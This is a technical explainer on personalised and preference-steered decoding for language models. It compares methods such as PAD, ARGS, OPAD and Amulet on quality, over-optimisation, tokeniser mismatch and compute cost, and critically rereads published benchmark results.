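With *k* = 2, step 3 would keep only "significant" and "clear" in the example. Later steps can't restore a dropped token, so "statistically" would never get a reward, and the expert user would get "significant" at any λ.

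The user may still get something similar, since the sentence could go on to give a p-value. But when a preference depends on one rare word, other words can't satisfy it. If someone wants a particular dialect word and the base model ranks it eleventh, PAD can't write it at that position.

*SyRuP* (2026) describes a method for making a model follow its system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's text. The method also scores only the top *k* tokens, to keep the base model's fluency and avoid computing rewards for the whole vocabulary. It adds another score, which measures how much the system prompt raises a token's logit compared with a neutral prompt. This score resembles PAD's log-ratio, except that both of the logits it compares come from the base model.

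Raising *k* seems to help little. Chen and colleagues found that it made the vocabulary slightly more varied but had minimal effect on how well answers matched a preference. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ARGS, which scores unfinished text with an ordinary reward model. Increasing the candidates from 10 to 20 changed its average reward from 3.23 to 3.20.

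A likely reason is that low-ranked tokens have too little probability for the reward to make up the difference. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.5 and the eleventh has 0.005, the eleventh needs a reward about 4.6 higher to outscore the top candidate at λ = 1.

A fixed *k* can also keep too many candidates. After "was statistically", the base model might give "significant" 97% and spread the rest over thousands of tokens, but step 3 still keeps nine of them. A token with a probability of 0.1% needs a reward lead of 6.9 to outscore "significant" at λ = 1, but only 1.4 at λ = 5. The safeguard in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, which drops tokens far less likely than the top one, would remove such candidates if applied to the base model's probabilities. A program could also skip the reward wherever the base model gives one token nearly all the probability.

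### Taking the top token or sampling

The steering formula gives each candidate a probability, but step 5 uses greedy decoding, which always picks the candidate with the highest total. If step 5 sampled from those probabilities instead, the expert user would get "statistically" 50% of the time (up from 15% without steering), "significant" 34% of the time and "clear" 15%.

Programs that sample usually divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 favours the top candidates. Dividing the totals by 0.7 raises the chance of "statistically" to 57%. Whether the program divides before or after adding the rewards is easy to overlook in code, but it can change the ranking. If the program divides only the base model's log-probabilities by 0.7 and then adds the rewards, the ranking is the same as if λ were lowered to 0.7. This is below the threshold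 of 0.75, so "significant" becomes the most likely word again.

Chen and colleagues compared greedy decoding and sampling with best-of-N, in which the base model writes ten complete responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. They used a temperature of 0.7 for sampling and best-of-N, and averaged three runs:

| Decoding | Helpful | Harmless | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.92 |
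| Steering, greedy | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Steering, sampling | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Best of 10 | 1.21 | 1.09 | −0.78 |

Greedy decoding and sampling performed about equally well. Sampling scored 0.10 higher on humour, but its humour score had a spread of 0.12 between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, which makes it easier to test.

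Best-of-N did best on harmlessness but barely changed the humour score, while steering raised it by about 1.7 points. If the base model seldom jokes, all ten responses are likely to be serious. Also, whatever the reward, keeping the best of *N* samples moves the distribution over responses by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1.4 for ten samples. When the program samples for the expert user in the example, the divergence is 0.35 at that one token. Five such tokens give a total divergence of 1.75, which is more than best-of-ten can reach.

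### Good tokens, bad answers

Steering can produce a poor response even when the reward for each token is accurate on its own. Suppose a user enjoys one joke in an answer but finds four tiresome. If no answer in the training data has more than one joke, the user prefers the funnier answer in every comparison, and the reward model correctly learns to reward tokens that begin a joke. During steering, it can reward those tokens in every paragraph, so the response can end up with too many jokes. The reward model reads the text so far, so it could in principle lower the reward after the first joke, but it would learn to do this only if the training data included answers with too many jokes.

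Greedy decoding can make this worse because it always picks the highest-scoring option, however small the lead. Suppose that after every sentence the base model gives the end marker a probability of 55% and a new sentence 45%, a gap of 0.20 in log-probability. The user likes detail, so the new sentence has a reward 0.30 higher than the end marker. At λ = 1, the new sentence scores 0.10 higher overall, so greedy decoding chooses it every time and the answer continues until it reaches the length limit. With sampling, the same reward would lengthen the answer by only about 0.3 sentences on average.

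Real base models become more likely to stop as an answer gets longer, which limits the problem. A similar problem may still have affected the most detailed of PAD's four offer letters, which breaks off mid-sentence in its eighth numbered clause. Chen and colleagues note that the letter exceeded the length limit.

### Over-optimisation

Both examples are mild cases of over-optimisation, in which steering raises the reward model's score without improving the output for the user. Wang, Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen as λ grows. In over-steering, the text degenerates and even the reward falls, as with the gibberish ARGS produced at a weight of 1.5. In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while an independent judge rates the answers lower.

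They demonstrated reward hacking by using ARGS to steer Qwen3-8B at weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GPT-4 compared 300 of the steered answers with unsteered ones. They found no sign of hacking at 0.5. At higher weights the average reward rose, but the steered answer won or tied in fewer than 40% of comparisons. A developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen a weight that made the answers worse. Chen and colleagues selected λ by reward, so their selection method could not have detected this problem.

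When Wang, Lin and colleagues capped each token's reward at 5 or 2, the average reward fell, but GPT-4 judged the answers better at the larger weights. With the cap at 2, reward hacking didn't occur even at the larger weights.

If every token reward lies between 0 and *B*, steering can change the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda B}$. For λ = 2 and *B* = 2, this is about 55. Without a cap, at the same λ, a token with a reward of 10 would have its odds against a token with a reward of 0 multiplied by about 485 million.

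PAD has no such cap, and adding one seems sensible as long as it isn't so low that it removes the personalisation along with the errors. In the worked example, a cap of 1 lowers the total for "statistically" from −0.497 to −0.897, which puts it just below "significant", at −0.893.

### When steering fails at every weight

A large λ does not cause every failure. Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested Controlled Decoding, which trains a separate network to predict the final reward from unfinished text. On Qwen3-8B, the method raised the average reward modestly, from 2.76 to 3.09 on one set of prompts and from 2.95 to 3.10 on another.

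The method didn't work on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With one reward model, the steered answers were worse than the unsteered ones even at small weights, and they got worse quickly as the weight grew. With another reward model, the best result was a gain of 0.06, which Wang, Lin and colleagues treat as noise. Doubling the training data and trying other network designs didn't help. ARGS did improve the same base model, so the researchers suspect that the trained network had not learned to predict rewards on new prompts.

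If quality rises and then falls as the reward weight λ increases, the rewards are useful but the weight is too large past the peak. If quality falls as soon as λ rises above zero, the token rewards are probably wrong for this base model, and no positive λ will help.

### Reshaping the reward

Lowering λ protects against over-optimisation but also preserves the base model's tendencies. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. Steering with these rewards at λ = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23%. Steering with rewards of 3 for the neutral answer and 0 for the other raises it to 69%, and the user's average reward, measured by the original values, rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

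Exaggerating the user's preferences can serve the user better if the exaggeration is limited. Wang, Lin and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here the designer chooses a reward between 0 and *B*, and the steering formula determines the second move. They prove that the best reward is *B* for every response the user values above some threshold *m*, and 0 for every response below it. The best *m* is the average value to the user of the responses that this steering produces, because making a response more likely raises that average only if the user values the response above it.

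Take three answers with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that the user values at 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1 and *B* = 2, the threshold is 1.43, so only the last answer gets a reward. The user's average comes to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0+0.3\times 1+0.2\,e^{2}\times 2}{0.5+0.3+0.2\,e^{2}}=1.43$$

which equals the threshold, as the theorem requires. Steering with the user's own values, which have the same maximum, gives an average of 1.35.

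A hard threshold can flip a reward from 0 to *B* over a tiny difference in value, and it treats all good answers alike. The practical version is therefore a smooth curve:

$$\tilde r=B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(r-m)\big)$$

where *r* is the original reward and α sets the steepness. To estimate *m* for Controlled Decoding, the program has the base model write ten answers to a prompt, scores them, and searches for the value that satisfies the condition. For ARGS it uses the ten candidate tokens instead, weighted by their base probabilities.

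The average rewards in the main experiments were:

| Prompts and base model | No steering | Controlled Decoding | With shaping | ARGS | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| SHP, Qwen | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama | −0.24 | – | – | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| SHP, Llama | 1.62 | – | – | 2.97 | 3.29 |

HH-RLHF and SHP are public preference datasets. Shaping improved the reward in all six comparisons, but some of the gains are small. In a separate test on the second row, adding random noise to the reward that guided plain ARGS raised its score from 3.26 to 3.31, so a difference of 0.05 evidently means little. The empty cells are there because Wang, Lin and colleagues didn't try shaping where Controlled Decoding had failed, so the study has no evidence that shaping works in those cases.

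The same reward model guided the writing and scored the results in this table. In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as good as or better than the unshaped ones in 67% of comparisons on average. This figure counts ties as successes, so two identical methods would score above 50%.

In one test that used a different reward model to score the answers, shaping improved plain ARGS's score only from −4.58 to −4.52. The two reward models scored the same answer highest out of ten for only 20% of prompts, compared with the 10% expected by chance. A gain on one reward model may therefore mean little to a person whose preferences are closer to the other.

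All these experiments used one reward for all users. In a personalised system, the threshold would depend on the user as well as the prompt, and any error in *w* would be exaggerated along with the user's true preferences. For PAD, a simple cap on the token reward is easier to try first.

### When the two models split text differently

Steps 4 and 5 assume that both models score the same tokens, but model families use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, Gemma has about 256,000, and Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have 32,000 each. PAD's single reward model steers all four families, but Chen and colleagues never mention the mismatch.

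Matching tokens by their number in the vocabulary would add one word's reward to the score of an unrelated word. The reward scores of these base models mostly improved, so Chen and colleagues presumably converted the tokens, but the paper doesn't explain how. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by using a reward model and base model from the same family in each experiment.

Matching tokens by their text is better but still incomplete. Suppose the base model writes "statistically" as "statist" followed by "ically", and the reward model has the whole word as one token. Training raised that token's probability from 0.10 to 0.40. The reward model also has a token "statist", whose probability was 0.0001 both before and after training. A program that looks up "statist" finds a log-ratio of 0, so the expert user's preference has no effect.

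The program should instead add up the probabilities of all the reward model's tokens that begin with "statist". If these two are the only such tokens, the log-ratio is log(0.4001/0.1001) = 1.39, close to the expert score of 1.4 in the worked example.

There are several known ways to bridge two tokenisers:

| Approach | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens only | Reward the tokens whose text appears in both vocabularies, and give the others 0 | Long or technical words often get no reward |
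| Re-tokenising | Turn each candidate continuation back into text, cut it up with the reward model's tokeniser, and add the log-ratios of the pieces | Needs a separate pass for each candidate, and misjudges unfinished words |
| Working in bytes | Convert both models' probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, and combine those | Takes more steps and is harder to program |
| Scoring longer pieces | Let the base model propose several whole words or sentences, and have the reward model score their text | The reward can't influence choices inside a piece |
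| Replacing the vocabulary | Give the reward model the base model's tokeniser and train it further | Ties the reward model to one family |

Re-tokenising works well for PAD's ten candidates if the program waits for complete words. A developer who hasn't yet trained a reward model can avoid re-tokenising by building it on a small model with the same tokeniser as the base model. The small network that Ma and colleagues steer with doesn't need its own tokeniser, because it takes the base model's internal states as input.

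## Estimating the cost in time and memory

To estimate how much extra time and memory steering will take, a developer can count the forward passes per token, the weights in memory and the caches.

### How to count

A forward pass is one run of a model over its input that produces a probability distribution over the next token. It takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion weights. With a single user, reading the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic, because the GPU has to read every weight from its memory for each new token. At the usual two bytes each, 8 billion weights take up 16 GB. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, and three in a row take at least 14.4 milliseconds.

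The cache stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Llama 3 8B stores two lists of 128 numbers for each of 8 attention heads in each of 32 layers, or about 131 kilobytes per token. A 2,048-token prompt with a 128-token response takes 285 megabytes. A cache works for only one model and one text, so running a second model or the same model with a different prompt requires another cache.

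In total,

$$\text{memory}\approx 2\text{ bytes}\times\text{distinct weights}+\text{tokens}\times\text{cache bytes per token, summed over caches}$$

Every model also has to process the prompt before the first token can appear, so steering lengthens that initial wait too.

### What PAD costs

PAD's formula needs the base, trained and reference distributions at each step, which means three passes per token and three caches. Chen and colleagues measured the cost on one H100:

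| Decoding | Time | Relative to base | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 120 s | 1.0 | 16,950 MB |
| Steering, greedy | 256 s | 2.1 | 34,045 MB |
| Steering, sampling | 358 s | 3.0 | 34,045 MB |
| Best of 10 | 1,250 s | 10.4 | 34,045 MB |

The number of answers these times cover is not reported. It must be many, since 120 seconds for one 128-token answer would be almost a second per token. Only the ratios between the times carry over to other systems.

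Three passes through models of similar size should take about three times as long as one. Steering with sampling did take about that long, but greedy steering took only 2.1 times as long. The greedy answers may have been shorter, since both methods need the same passes and drawing one of ten candidates at random takes almost no time. A factor of three is the safer assumption for planning.

Best-of-10 could take less time than its figure of about 1,250 seconds. Writing ten answers one after another would take 1,200 seconds, which leaves about 50 for scoring them all. Steering added 136 seconds to a single set of answers. Scoring finished text is faster because the reward model can process all of a response's tokens in one pass. If the GPU writes the ten answers as a batch, it reads the weights once per step for all ten, and the total time could fall below that of steering.

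Memory only doubled, probably because the trained model and the reference model share their weights. Three separate models would have tripled it to about 51,000 MB. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they loaded the models, but they trained an adapter on top of a frozen Llama 3 8B, so a program can get the trained probabilities with the adapter switched on and the reference probabilities with it switched off.

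The memory figures fit this explanation well. Steering added 17,095 MB, which is 145 MB more than the base model's total. A rank-8 adapter on every weight matrix in the 32 layers has 21.0 million weights, and the head has 16.8 million. At four bytes per weight, together they take 144 MB (counting 1,048,576 bytes per megabyte). The match is probably this close partly by luck, since the extra cache also takes some memory. Sharing weights doesn't reduce the number of passes, because the program still has to run the model once with the adapter and once without it.

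It may seem tempting to share the base model's weights too. If the base model and the reference model are identical, however, their log-probabilities cancel when λ and *w* are both 1:

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}+\log\hat{\pi}_{\theta}-\log\hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\hat{\pi}_{\theta}$$

The result is the fine-tuned model, which needs one pass. Chen and colleagues mainly used a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B as their base model, so the terms didn't cancel exactly. Still, anyone who can run the adapter directly should try that first.

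All these measurements come from answers of at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. At that length, three caches take less than 0.9 GB, but a 32,000-token conversation would need 4.2 GB per cache, or 12.6 GB for all three.

### Using a smaller reward model, or fewer of them

The extra pass takes less time and memory with a smaller reward model. In one of the pairings in *PARM*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model steers a 65-billion-parameter base model, so the extra pass uses about 11% as many weights as the base model's pass. A PAD-style reward with a reference pass would raise that to 22%.

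*PARM* measured times for a smaller pair, in which reward models built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama steer Llama 2 7B towards a mix of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. PARM needs one reward model for all three preferences, while GenARM needs three. MOD-w2s also uses three small models, each fine-tuned for one preference. The times are for 512 tokens on one Nvidia A40:

| Method | Time | Trained parameters | Hypervolume |
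|---|---|---|---|
| PARM | 39.0 s | 1.53 million | 82.1 |
| GenARM | 48.4 s | 4.59 million | 44.4 |
| MOD-w2s | 59.0 s | 4.59 million | 42.9 |

*PARM* describes its inference as *k* times faster than GenARM's for *k* preferences, which would be three times here. The measured speed-up is 1.24 times, because both methods also have to run the base model. GenARM's two additional reward models add 9.4 seconds, or 4.7 seconds each. Subtracting 4.7 seconds from PARM's time suggests that the base model alone would take about 34 seconds, so PARM's reward model adds around 14% to that. This estimate assumes every reward-model pass takes equally long, but it is close to the ratio of the weights, about 16%.

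With a small reward model, the overhead of steering can drop from PAD's factor of two or three to a level most operators would hardly notice. The effect on quality is harder to judge, because there is no result for a larger reward model on this task, though PARM clearly beat the other two methods with the same small backbone.

### Dropping the reward model

A language model's probabilities change when its prompt states a preference. Some methods use this change as the token reward, which removes the need for a second model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, call their version OPAD. At each step, the program runs the base model with the preference in the prompt and again without it, then scores each candidate *v* as

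$$\log p_{\mathrm{with}}(v)+\lambda\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{with}}(v)}{p_{\mathrm{without}}(v)}$$

(The printed reward also includes the log-ratio of the previous token. That term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels.)

Suppose the next word is either "photovoltaic" or "solar". Without a stated preference, the base model gives "photovoltaic" a probability of 10%. A request for expert answers raises it to 30%. OPAD raises it further, to 46% with λ = 0.5 and to 62% with λ = 1. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for personal preferences.

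OPAD needs two passes and two caches but only one set of weights. As expected, with Vicuna 7B it about doubled the time per token, from 36.9 to 73.1 milliseconds, but barely changed peak memory, which was 13,824 MB with OPAD and 13,961 MB without it. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

The benefit of the second pass depends on the base model. Zhu and colleagues compared OPAD with ordinary prompting on requests such as answering like an experienced researcher, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. With Vicuna 7B, OPAD won 56% of comparisons and lost 7.5%. With Vicuna 33B, it won 39.5% and lost 12.5%. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, it won only 30% and lost 23%. They conclude that OPAD works best for mid-sized models, which have enough knowledge to answer but don't follow instructions perfectly. A larger model often follows the prompt without the second pass, so doubling the time improves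 its answers less.

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two distributions but adjusts the result over many rounds for each token. Each round pushes the probabilities further toward the preference, with a penalty for moving too far. A formula gives each round's result directly, so sixty rounds over Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens take well under 1% of the arithmetic in one forward pass.

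The rounds may not be necessary at all. Each update is a weighted sum of log *p*<sub>with</sub>, log *p*<sub>without</sub> and the results of earlier rounds, so the final score always has the same form as OPAD's, only with a different λ. With Amulet's published settings, the printed update rule gives

$$\lambda\approx 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{T-1}$$

for *T* rounds, or about 3.5 for 20 rounds, 4.6 for 60 and 5.1 for 100. A program could multiply once by 4.6 and skip the loop.

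This sum never stops growing, so the probabilities don't settle. *Amulet*'s proof that they converge requires a step size below 1/3 with these settings, but the experiments used 10. The growing weight would explain why most runs did best with 40 to 80 rounds and got worse with more.

A weight of 4.6 is very strong and would raise the probability of "photovoltaic" from 30% to 99.5%. Zhu and colleagues found that OPAD already lost more comparisons than it won at λ = 2 (49% to 39%), yet GPT-4o preferred Amulet's answers to those from ordinary prompting. The two papers used different judges and mostly different models, so it's unclear which result would hold elsewhere, and it makes sense to test several weights with either method.

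*Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two preferences by giving the same base model two prompts. It borrows from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. In Persona-judge, the model drafts up to four tokens under one preference and checks them under the other, and then the roles switch. The program keeps a token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *q* is the drafter's probability for the token and *p* is the judge's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the judge assigns a higher probability than the drafter does.

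Persona-judge proves that this rule makes the resulting tokens follow the judge's distribution exactly, so the drafter doesn't affect which words are likely within a round. In effect, the method writes a few tokens under one prompt, then a few under the other. It could get nearly the same text by switching prompts directly.

Drafting doesn't save time here because the drafter is as large as the judge. A round with four drafted tokens takes four drafting passes and one checking pass, and produces at most five tokens. If the judge accepts each token with 80% probability, a round yields 3.4 tokens on average, or about 1.5 passes per token. The average reward score was 0.93 with drafts of four tokens and between 0.82 and 0.89 with drafts of one, two, three, five or six. There is no obvious reason why four should work best, so the headline result, which uses four, may be partly due to chance.

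All three methods avoid training, which makes them easy to try. But they depend entirely on how well the base model interprets a preference stated in words, and they can't learn from a user's choices.

### Reusing the base model's hidden states

A separate reward model has to process text that the base model has already processed. Ma and colleagues avoid this repetition by giving their small scoring network, the ranker, the hidden states from which the base model computes its logits. In their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each hidden state is a list of 3,584 numbers.

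The ranker uses three of these states, taken from the ends of the question, the user's profile and the response. The profile is text, such as three of the user's earlier headlines or a summary of past reviews, so the system learns no separate parameters for each user. The ranker joins the states into one list of 10,752 numbers and passes it through three linear layers to get a score. The default version has 2.8 million parameters, nearly all in the first layer.

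Training works as follows:

1. For each training prompt, the base model writes 64 candidate responses, with the user's profile in the prompt.
2. A program labels each candidate with its ROUGE-L score against the text that the user actually wrote. ROUGE-L measures shared wording through the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.
3. The program rescales the labels for each prompt to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the ranker learns which candidate is better rather than which prompt is easier.
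4. The ranker learns to predict these labels by minimising the squared error.

The rejected candidates are useful training material because they are fluent and on topic, but not what this user would have written. Switching to pairwise losses made little difference to performance, and increasing the ranker from 1 million to 30 million parameters changed the score by at most 0.006 on any dataset.

The 30-million-parameter ranker beat four general-purpose reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at choosing among 64 finished responses on all nine datasets. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned for each dataset did better than the ranker, which achieved 45% to 94% of that model's gain.

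It is less clear that the ranker adapts to the individual user. When Ma and colleagues gave it other users' information instead of the right user's on the three recommendation datasets, the score of the chosen responses changed by at most 0.0008. They attribute this to the base model having already used the profile when writing the candidates. The ranker seems to learn what people's own writing tends to look like in each dataset, rather than what one person prefers.

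#### Steering with the ranker

The same ranker can also guide the writing. To save effort, it acts only when the base model is uncertain, which the program measures by the entropy of the next-token distribution:

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 when the uncertainty equals an even choice among about 2.7 tokens. If it is 1 or less, the program takes the base model's top token. Otherwise it calculates the gradient of the ranker's score, *g*, which is the direction in which a small change to the current hidden state would raise the score fastest. Multiplying *g* by the base model's output matrix *W*, which normally turns hidden states into logits, gives an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary:

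$$\text{new logits}=\text{old logits}+\alpha_t\,Wg,\qquad \alpha_t=5\times\frac{H_t-1}{8-1}$$

The strength α is 0.71 at an entropy of 2 and stops rising at 5, when the entropy reaches 8. The first three tokens of a response get no steering.

This adds very little computation. The multiplication by *W* takes about 7% as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and the program needed it for only 4% to 39% of tokens, depending on the dataset. But the ranker learned from the final states of complete responses, so during steering it has the same problem with incomplete responses as ARGS.

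Ma and colleagues report that a steered response was about as good as the best of two to four sampled responses on the short and long writing tasks, and the best of one or two on recommendations. Results varied a lot between datasets. Steering beat the best of 64 samples on tweets but did worse than a single sample on news headlines (0.136 against 0.144).

Even the modest gain may not come from steering. The steered text uses greedy decoding, while the candidates come from sampling at a temperature of 1, which sometimes picks poor words. Ma and colleagues also tried other settings, including one with a fifth of the default strength. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

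| Dataset | Default steering | One-fifth strength | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| Paper titles | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.396 |
| Tweets | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.412 |
| Questions on art | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.155 |
| Questions on lifestyle | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.149 |
| Questions on society | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.150 |
| Amazon recommendations | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.265 |
| Yelp recommendations | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.192 |
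| Google recommendations | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.169 |

Weakening the steering left scores the same or slightly higher on every dataset except art. Steering far fewer tokens made no consistent difference. These results suggest that greedy decoding accounts for most of the improvement over a single sample, but the test did not include a run without steering to confirm this. The evidence for the ranker's value comes from using it to choose among complete responses.

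#### The measured times

Ma and colleagues timed the selection of one response from 64 on an Nvidia RTX A6000:

| Stage | Time for 64 candidates |
|---|---|
| Writing short responses | 0.65 s |
| Computing the hidden states again | 0.13 s |
| Scoring with the ranker | 0.0001 s |
| Scoring with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 2.38 s |

The ranker is over 20,000 times faster than the large reward model if the hidden states are already available. Ma and colleagues' program doesn't save them while generating text, so recomputing them takes 0.13 seconds, and the ranker is then only 18 times faster. Including text generation, a user would wait about 0.8 seconds with the ranker and 3.0 seconds with the reward model. Part of that gap comes from software, since the base model ran on vLLM, a fast serving program, and the reward models didn't.

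For long answers, generating the 64 candidates takes about 11 seconds, so a faster ranker would do little to shorten the wait, and generating fewer candidates would help more.

### Serving many users at once

Companies usually batch many users' conversations together, so that the GPU reads the weights once per step for all of them. PAD suits batching in one respect, because all users share the same backbone and *w* is just an extra input for each row of the batch. PARM needs a little more care because its adapter depends on the user's preferences. The server has to apply each user's small matrix separately instead of merging it into the shared weights.

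LatentPersonal, a method from Chen, Zhu and colleagues' *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), puts one short vector per user between the two thin matrices of a shared adapter. It needs no second model and adds almost no time, but it changes the base model's computation, so it isn't steering.

A server that steers has to do several things that an ordinary one doesn't:

- Keep the base model and the reward model in step, so that both have processed the same text before the program picks a token.
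- Store each user's *w*, λ and stated preference, and apply them to the right row.
- Keep a cache for every distribution in every conversation.
- Handle rows that finish, or that need a different number of reward-model tokens when the tokenisers differ.

The caches limit how many users a GPU can serve more than the single-user measurements suggest. An 8-billion-parameter base model alone leaves 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB for caches, enough for about 220 conversations at PAD's maximum length. PAD leaves 48 GB and needs three caches per conversation, so only about 56 conversations fit, a quarter as many, before counting the additional passes. A small reward model with small caches would avoid most of this loss.

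### Access to the token scores

At every step, PAD needs the base model's log-probabilities for at least the top ten candidates, and the program must be able to choose the next token itself. Both are straightforward with downloaded weights, but hosted models often restrict them. A provider may return no log-probabilities, or return them only after the model has selected a token. Some providers let the caller raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, but that adjustment is fixed for the whole request, so it can't replace a token reward that changes with the text. Providers' rules differ and change, so they are worth checking before training begins.

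If a hosted model returns its top candidates for the next token and can continue from a partial response, a program could steer it with one request per token. A 500-token answer would then take 500 requests. If each request had a network delay of a tenth of a second, the delays alone would add 50 seconds.

OPAD and Amulet need scores for the same candidates under two prompts. Ma and colleagues' steering needs the hidden states and the output matrix, so in practice it requires access to the weights. Best-of-N with a separate reward model needs only finished text, so it works even with a hosted model that returns no scores, as long as the operator will pay for *N* answers.

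## Reading the published results

Chen and colleagues report that when PAD steered for one preference at a time, it raised the average reward score on a set of prompts called P-Soups from 0.32 to 1.28, and GPT-4 preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones 84% of the time. When a single answer had to satisfy three preferences at once, the average score was 0.85 and GPT-4 preferred the steered answers 78% of the time.

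### How the test worked

P-Soups is a small set of general questions that Personalized Soups, a paper on a rival method, selected from an older evaluation. Chen and colleagues added the validation prompts of HelpSteer2, about 1,000 in all. PAD's training data included other HelpSteer2 examples, so these prompts are probably closer than the P-Soups questions to what the reward model had seen. The base model was a version of Llama 3 8B with basic instruction training.

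The three preferences were for helpful, harmless and humorous responses. A "user" in these tests was a short written principle in the prompt, such as "Generate a response that is helpful, harmless, and humor." No real users took part.

Reward models and GPT-4 both scored the answers. Each of the three preferences had its own reward model, which scored each answer by itself. Two of these three models are built on GPT-2 Large, which dates from 2019. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, also scored helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared two answers at a time and gave each a mark from 1 to 10. One of the two always came from the unsteered base model, so the GPT-4 percentages are never direct comparisons between methods. The sample GPT-4 prompt in the paper covers harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, but not humour. Including level of detail may favour long answers.

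### Where the gain comes from

The average reward is the plain mean of the three scores, so it's easy to take apart. These are the P-Soups results:

| | Helpful | Harmless | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 | 0.32 |
| PAD, one preference at a time | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| PAD, three at once | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Humour accounts for 84% of the improvement when the model is steered toward one preference at a time, and all of it when steered toward three at once, because harmlessness then hardly changes and helpfulness falls below the base model's score. The drop in helpfulness is larger on HelpSteer2, from 0.56 to 0.36, where GPT-4 favoured the steered answer for helpfulness only 43% of the time.

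Steering for one preference at a time is also an easier test. It produces three separate sets of answers, each scored only on the quality it was steered toward, so the mean score doesn't show whether the funny answers were still helpful.

One of the paper's examples makes the humour scores harder to trust. It uses the question about self-sufficient living spaces, with all three preferences. PAD's answer recommends rainwater harvesting, solar panels, a recycling system and a vegetable garden, but contains no jokes. The answer from prompting alone is worse, since it treats humour as a feature of the building and suggests decorations that "bring joy and positivity". GPT-4 preferred PAD's answer for its practical content.

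### Comparing like with like

Most of the rival methods had to satisfy all three preferences at once, with equal weights. The fair comparison is therefore with PAD's 0.85 and 78%, rather than its 1.28 and 84%:

| Method | Mean reward, P-Soups | GPT-4, P-Soups | Mean reward, HelpSteer2 | GPT-4, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences in the prompt | 0.18 | 76% | 0.06 | 60% |
| MORLHF | 0.68 | 33% | 0.43 | 58% |
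| Personalized Soups | −0.09 | 81% | 0.09 | 68% |
| MetaAligner | 0.32 | 71% | 0.22 | 72% |
| MOD | 0.74 | 74% | 0.56 | 59% |
| PAD | 0.85 | 78% | 0.70 | 69% |

MORLHF fine-tunes the model on a weighted sum of rewards. Personalized Soups averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, and MOD mixes their next-token predictions. MetaAligner uses another model to rewrite the finished answer.

PAD has the highest reward score on both sets of prompts, ahead of MOD. When GPT-4 judges the responses, Personalized Soups ranks first on P-Soups and MetaAligner ranks first on HelpSteer2, with PAD second on both. No other method does well on both reward score and GPT-4's judgement, which is probably the best argument for PAD in these results.

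The gap between 81% and 78% means very little. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of P-Soups prompts, but in ten of the thirteen rows of their results every GPT-4 percentage is an even number, as it would be with 50 prompts. With that many prompts, each average would have a standard error of about 3 points.

Only prompting and MetaAligner have results for one preference at a time. Prompting scored 0.30 on P-Soups. The paper reports an average of 0.21 for MetaAligner, but this must be an error, since its three scores (1.75, 0.89 and −0.74) average 0.63. PAD's 1.28 is still about twice the corrected average.

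Chen and colleagues also count PAD as best on seven of ten measures. The count seems to use the results for one preference at a time, and it includes two ties and two averages of the other measures.

### Did the judges also label the training pairs?

Ranking the methods by reward gives a very different order from ranking them by GPT-4's judgments. Across the ten methods that gave a single set of P-Soups answers, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.18. MORLHF ranks third by reward but last by GPT-4, while Personalized Soups ranks last by reward but first by GPT-4.

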